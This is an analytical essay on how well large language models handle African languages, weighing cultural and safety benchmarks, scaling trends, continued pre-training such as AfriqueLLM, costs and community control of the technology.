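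Tonja and colleagues conclude that language is the main limitation. They point out that scores fell by 13 to 47 points on inference but by only 2 to 19 on Afri-MCQA, and treat the smaller drop as the gap in cultural knowledge. This reasoning is doubtful because both versions of an Afri-MCQA question need the same cultural knowledge, so the drop between them also measures language. The English score is better evidence about culture but still imperfect, since a model may know about a dish and fail to recognise it in a photograph.

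The four answer options also inflate the models' scores. Without them, Gemini answered about 38% of the written questions correctly in both English and the African languages. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 got 20% right in English and 7% in the African languages. GPT-4o-mini graded these answers and may be inaccurate in languages such as Tigrinya or Kikuyu, so native speakers checked 50 answers in each of eight languages. Their ratings showed the same pattern.

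When the multiple-choice questions came as recordings in African languages, Gemini still got 73% right, but the smaller models did little better than guessing because they had trouble with the speech itself. In control experiments, the Qwen models named the right language only 2% to 4% of the time, and the smaller models' transcripts had at least 85 errors for every 100 words. Their scores on the spoken questions are therefore almost useless as a measure of their knowledge of African culture.

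### Culture or trivia?

A critic could say that cultural questions mostly test facts, such as a president's birthplace, that don't help anyone with practical tasks like opening a bank account. The instructions for Afri-MCQA partly support this criticism. They include one sample question about the birthplace of the person in the picture and another about which brand the person leads as chief executive.

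But annotators also have instructions to avoid simple questions such as "What is this?" and to write ones that require counting, multi-step reasoning or local common sense. In another sample, the picture shows ingredients and the question is which national dish people often make with them. The categories include food, transport, clothing and everyday life, and the wrong options must seem plausible to an outsider. A model that can't recognise common foods would be a poor source of advice about diet, so at least some of these questions test useful knowledge. Tonja and colleagues did not test whether higher-scoring models give people more helpful answers.

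The objection applies less to Injongo, because its tasks are things people would ask an assistant to do. In a money transfer, for example, getting the amount wrong is a serious mistake.

### Which languages are ready for safety tests?

Local knowledge matters for safety too. *AfriGuard* (2026) is a collection of safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages, with English translations, for training models to flag or refuse dangerous requests. One sample response is a refusal to write a speech with unfounded claims of a foreign-backed coup. Such a speech could be far more dangerous in some countries than in others, and a test translated from American English might not include such a request.

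Azime and colleagues sorted African languages into four levels of readiness for safety tests. A "ready" language is a good candidate for a safety benchmark, but models may still be unsafe to use in it.

| Level | Number of languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Swahili, Hausa, Amharic, Yoruba |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Xhosa, Twi, West Central Oromo |
| Emerging | 33 | Wolof, Tigrinya, Lingala |
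| Foundational support needed | All others, over 1,900 | Tigré, Wolaytta |

They put every language outside FLORES in the bottom level, except Nigerian Pidgin, which they included because it has so many speakers. For the remaining 58 languages, they looked at the amount of text in FineWeb2, how well Gemini translated into the language, the number of speakers, and whether any country where people speak it has a national AI policy. They treated translation as a key indicator but gave no formula or cut-off points, so it is hard to check why a language is at one level and not the next. For example, they rated Twi "mostly ready" but Akan, which includes Twi, only "emerging".

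The policy criterion is the weakest of the four, since a country's AI policy may do nothing for most of its languages. It also does little to distinguish between languages, because 41 of the 57 in FLORES are spoken in at least one country with such a policy.

A more basic problem is that ranking languages by their existing resources puts the least protected ones last. Azime and colleagues themselves warn that poor translation can hide dangerous behaviour, yet a poor translation score pushes a language down their list. This order has a practical defence, because a safety test needs people who can write and check the prompts, and a model that at least understands them. If a model replies to a dangerous request in Fon with nonsense, it has neither refused nor helped, so the result is hard to interpret. Starting with widely spoken languages also protects more people sooner.

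That defence justifies the order in which researchers build benchmarks, but not the order in which funders support languages. Money for text, translators and basic tests would do more for Fon than for Swahili. The recommendations partly reflect this. Azime and colleagues want governments to include languages in their AI policies and pay for local talent, and universities to build good test sets. They also intend the four levels to guide investment, but they don't say which level should be funded first.

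So far the tests cover the better-resourced languages. *TukaBench* (2026), which tests whether users can get models to answer harmful requests the models should refuse, covers six African languages from the top level and one, isiXhosa, from the second.

The ranking also needs updating. The Wikipedia counts are from June 2025, and the models behind the performance figures, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1, came out in 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may translate some of the "emerging" languages well enough to move them up a level. Languages outside FLORES can't move up this way until somebody translates a test set into them.

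## Will larger models close the gap on their own?

If newer models keep improving in African languages without anyone making a special effort, speakers could wait for them, and much of the work in Adelani's papers may prove unnecessary.

Recent scores make it plausible that larger models will close the gap on their own. In October 2025, Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* compared Claude models' scores on translated MMLU exam questions with their scores in English. The best Yoruba score was 78.9% of the English one, and the best Swahili score was 89.5%. By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting 98.5% for Yoruba and 99.2% for Swahili with Claude Fable 5.2, against 99.6% for French. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different translations of the exam. Still, Yoruba's shortfall fell from 21 points to less than two in about a year.

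Sahara, a leaderboard for African languages run by the UBC NLP research group at the University of British Columbia, shows a similar trend. In March 2026 it listed GPT-4.1 at 36.0, GPT-5 at 50.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 55.7. Size helps as well. Llama 3.1 scored 21.1 with 8 billion parameters and 26.6 with 70 billion. But newer models don't always score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.1, below its predecessor's 40.8. The overall score is an average of four others, and on one of those GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B both scored about 11.

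Part of this progress may also have taken special effort, such as collecting, buying or translating African text. Companies disclose too little about their training data to rule this out. Anthropic's table includes only two African languages, both among the best resourced. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 large and small models and found support for 41 African languages out of about 2,000. A high score on a translated American exam is also weak evidence of local knowledge, which Afri-MCQA found lacking even in a strong model.

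Adelani does not seem to have answered the scaling argument directly in his talks and interviews of 2025 and 2026. However, Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* describes his research project as aiming to extend language models to hundreds of low-resource languages with methods that need less data and computing. This suggests that he doesn't expect larger models to close the gap on their own. The reply below is an inference from papers he co-wrote, and he might put it differently.

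### Size and generation

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025), on which Adelani is last author, combines 22 datasets covering 64 African languages. AfroBench-Lite, a version that is cheaper to run, has seven tasks in 14 African languages and English. The table gives average scores reported in *AfroBench* and by Azime and colleagues. The results are from 2025, and none of the models is current.

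| Model | English | African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 39.6 | 30.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.0 | 39.9 | 40.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| Llama 4 | 61.4 | 49.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |

Leaving out one task, intent detection, the gap between English and the African languages stayed at roughly 34 points when Gemma 2 tripled in size. The larger model scored about 4.5 points higher than the smaller one in English and about 4 points higher in the African languages. With intent detection included, the gains were 10.6 and 3.9 points, so the gap appears to widen, but most of that difference comes from the English score on that task, which jumped from 36 to 84. Llama 3.1 70B, which is larger still, did worse than Gemma 2 27B in the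 African languages.

Moving to a newer generation helped more than moving to a larger model. Gemma 3 27B has as many parameters as its predecessor but scored nine points higher in the African languages, while its English score fell slightly. Google built Gemma 3 to support many languages, so much of this gain may come from deliberate effort. But its score for translation into the African languages fell from 39.1 to 33.1. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the gap shrank by five points, but four of those came from a lower English score.

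Llama 4's small gap is probably an error. It scored 25.0 in English reading comprehension and 11.2 on the English knowledge questions, where guessing would give 25. Yet it solved 98% of the English arithmetic problems, so the low scores probably come from the format of its answers or from the scoring. Without those two tasks, Llama 4 averages 78.7 in English and 61.6 in the African languages, a gap of 17. GPT-4.1 and Gemini may have had a milder version of the problem. They scored 73.9 and 63.0 in English reading comprehension, far below the 93.7 of the much smaller Gemma 2 9B, so their real gaps may be wider than the table shows.

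Ojo and colleagues found that newer and larger models generally did better, but that gains on tasks requiring knowledge "remain limited". Claude's recent results have made this judgement out of date for Yoruba and Swahili, but nobody has published comparable scores for most of the other languages, partly because testing is expensive. Ojo and colleagues spent about $2,500 on each of the two commercial models they tested on the full AfroBench. In October 2025, their project page, McGill NLP's *How Good are Large Language Models on African Languages?*, still listed those two, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as the leaders.

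The full benchmark also gives a reason not to rely on general models alone. When a task had training examples, smaller models trained on them beat the best LLM by about 11.5 points on average.

### Training existing models further

Adelani's collaborators have also tested continued pre-training. In *Lugha-Llama*, Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on another 10 billion tokens, mainly from a corpus of African-language text. Scores on IrokoBench's knowledge task rose by up to eight points, with the largest gains in Igbo. In two further versions, English text made up 40% of the training mixture. English educational pages improved the knowledge scores in African languages, and English mathematics improved the arithmetic scores, so some of what the model learned in English seems to carry over.

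Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *AfriqueLLM*, again with Adelani as last author. They used about 26 billion tokens and 20 African languages. They started from six open models, though the abstract counts five: Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of Gemma 3 and three sizes of Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most of the text came from the web. The team limited each language to about a billion tokens so that the languages with the most text wouldn't dominate. Oromo had only 93 million, so the team trained the models on that text four times. They also included English, French, Portuguese and Arabic to keep the models from losing abilities they already had.

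The researchers then varied what they added to the web text. They had about a billion tokens of Python code, another billion of mathematics, and 324 million tokens of synthetic text, which GPT-4.1 had translated from English into 17 of the languages. They also had four million translated sentence pairs that had passed a quality filter. The table shows how the mixtures affected Gemma 3 12B.

| Added training text | Translation | Arithmetic | Knowledge | Inference |
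|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.5 | 24.1 | 48.2 | 39.8 |
| Web text only | 65.8 | 23.8 | 46.7 | 45.2 |
| Web text, code, mathematics, sentence pairs | 65.9 | 27.8 | 48.5 | 42.5 |
| Web text, code, mathematics, synthetic text | 66.2 | 30.9 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| All of these | 65.8 | 29.6 | 48.3 | 43.3 |

Web text alone made the model much better at translation and slightly worse at arithmetic and knowledge. The mixtures with code and mathematics reversed the losses, but no mixture raised the knowledge score by more than 0.3 points over the original.

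Yu and colleagues conclude that the choice of data matters most and that synthetic text brings consistent improvements, but they have little evidence for the second claim. They never tried the 12-billion-parameter model with code and mathematics alone, so its results don't show what the synthetic text contributed. They did try this with the 4-billion-parameter model, where adding synthetic text raised translation by 0.9 points and changed the other three scores by less than 0.3.

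They used the mixture with synthetic text for all six models and tested them on seven tasks. These averages are not comparable with the AfroBench-Lite ones above because the languages, prompts and translation scoring differed.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 49.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.3 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 31.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 | 59.1 |
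| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 | 63.6 |

With further training, the largest Qwen model overtook the original Gemma 3 27B, which is nearly twice its size and averaged 60.7. This was mostly because of Qwen's large leads in translation and arithmetic, and Gemma was still ahead on four of the seven tasks. The training lowered Qwen's English score by about 4% and Llama's by 11%.

Larger models did better within each family, but size was a poor predictor of performance across families. Qwen 3 officially supports few African languages and started with the lowest scores, yet it gained the most. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that a model's general ability matters more than the languages it already covers, and they attribute much of the difference to architecture. Their experiment can't establish that, because Qwen and Gemma also differ in training data. If they are right about general ability, it partly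 supports the case for scaling, since better general models would give African-language developers a better starting point.

A test with a newer Qwen model supports both sides, because scores rose with the new generation and again with deliberate work on African languages. Qwen 3.5 4B, which covers more languages, averaged 46.0 on the same 20 languages before the team trained it further, 14.5 points more than Qwen 3 4B. Further training on African text then added 11 points.

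But the gains did not spread to other languages. The team tested Qwen 3.5 on Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof, which were not among the 20. It averaged 32.3 before the extra training and 32.0 after. When the researchers added text in 30 more languages, including these five, the average rose to 48.6, and scores in the original 20 did not fall. This is the best evidence in Adelani's papers against waiting for larger models, because a language that nobody trains on may not improve when others do. However, the test used a small model. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3 gained 4.4 and 2.7 points in languages they had not trained on, and the largest commercial models may transfer more.

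None of the AfriqueLLM models is ready to serve as an assistant, because they can continue a text but have not been trained to follow instructions. Yu and colleagues say there is too little good instruction data in African languages. Lugha-Llama's scores show how much that training matters. The model averaged 45.9 when Yu and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, but only 21.0 in the AfroBench-Lite results that Azime and colleagues report, probably because it had no examples to follow.

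### Cost, hardware and speech

Better scores don't help people who can't afford or access the model. Claude Fable 5.2 got its near-equal results in Yoruba at the highest effort setting, which makes a model produce more text before it answers and raises the cost. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 97.7% of its English score in French but only 87.0% in Yoruba. A clinic that chooses the smaller model to save money loses much more performance in Yoruba than in French.

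Tokenization can also make a model more expensive to use in one language than in another. If a message takes twice as many tokens in isiZulu as in English, at the same price per token, the isiZulu speaker pays twice as much, waits longer for a reply of the same length, and can fit only half as long a document into the model's memory for a conversation. Falling prices reduce what both speakers pay but leave the ratio unchanged. Continued pre-training doesn't change it either, unless the developers also replace the tokenizer.

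A model that runs on the user's own device avoids the bill, and Adelani said in 2021 that he wanted models for ordinary computer chips. The main limit is memory. A model with *N* parameters stored at *b* bits each takes up *Nb*/8 bytes, so one with 14 billion parameters needs 28 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits and 7 gigabytes at 4 bits. A model with 4 billion needs only 2 gigabytes at 4 bits, which many phones can hold, though such compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat. This makes it especially useful that, in the AfriqueLLM results, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 scored as well after further training as the original Gemma 3 12B.

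Others are building small models too. The start-up Vambo AI has released MORENA, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters that it trained from scratch for 12 African languages, English and French (allAfrica, *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages*, 2026). A month earlier, the research arm of the cryptocurrency company Tether released translation models for 19 African languages that run on phones and laptops without an internet connection (Whitehead, *Tether Releases Open Offline Translation Models for 19 African Languages*, 2026). In a rural clinic with no reliable signal, such a model could be more useful than a better one that needs a connection, if it covers the patient's language.

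People who cannot read need models that work with speech, where Adelani's tests found a wider gap than in text. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* reports that technology for African languages still lags behind technology for languages of other regions, such as India, despite much more investment. IVADO describes a possible system that would work entirely by voice, without turning speech into text. This would suit languages that people rarely write and remove one step where a medical conversation can go wrong. But the system would still need many recordings, and without a transcript it would be harder to check whether it had recognized the speech correctly.

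For languages with hardly any text or recordings, Adelani is studying whether dictionaries, grammars and word lists could be enough to build tools. To translate a sentence, for example, a tool could give a model the dictionary entry for each word and the relevant grammar rules. IVADO reports no results yet. If the method works, it will probably work best with a strong general model, because the model has to apply rules it has only just read. Progress in large models would then help the smallest languages, but only those that have a dictionary and a grammar.

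### "Sold back to them"

Adelani told IVADO that collecting data is not enough. If a community lacks the technical knowledge to use its own data, he said, "the technology will be sold back to them." He wants communities to be able to make their own tools.

His own projects already use much that large companies give away. AfriqueLLM starts from models released by Meta, Google and Alibaba, uses translations by an OpenAI model, and received computing credits from Microsoft. Google and OpenAI gave credits for AfroBench. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep running it and, within the terms of its licence, train it further, even if the company that released it loses interest in African languages. The warning applies more clearly to closed models such as Claude and GPT, whose owners set the price and can change or withdraw them.

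As Adelani pointed out, however, open models are of little use to people who don't know how to adapt them. Finding people who can prepare the data and fix a failing run may be harder than getting the computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10²¹ for the largest AfriqueLLM model. At the efficiency Yu and colleagues report, that is roughly 1,800 hours on one of their Nvidia H100 chips, or a little over a day on the 64 they had. This estimate excludes trial runs. Few African universities have such a cluster, but a group could rent one for a short time.

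By this standard, AfriqueLLM is a limited success. Its six authors list affiliations in Canada, in Germany and at Microsoft, but none at an African institution. It shows that a well-connected university group can adapt a company's model, but not that a community of speakers can. According to an IVADO article, African start-ups have used Adelani's datasets to develop their own models, which is closer to what he wants, but the article doesn't name the start-ups. It also says that his group has no structured partnerships yet with Indigenous communities in Canada.

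A Hausa-speaking farmer may reasonably prefer a foreign assistant that works to a local one that doesn't. Local skill still matters to him, because a foreign company with no competitor can charge more, or drop Hausa if supporting it becomes unprofitable. The smallest languages may have too few speakers for any company to sell to. Those speakers depend on grants, volunteers and their own skills, however good the largest models become.
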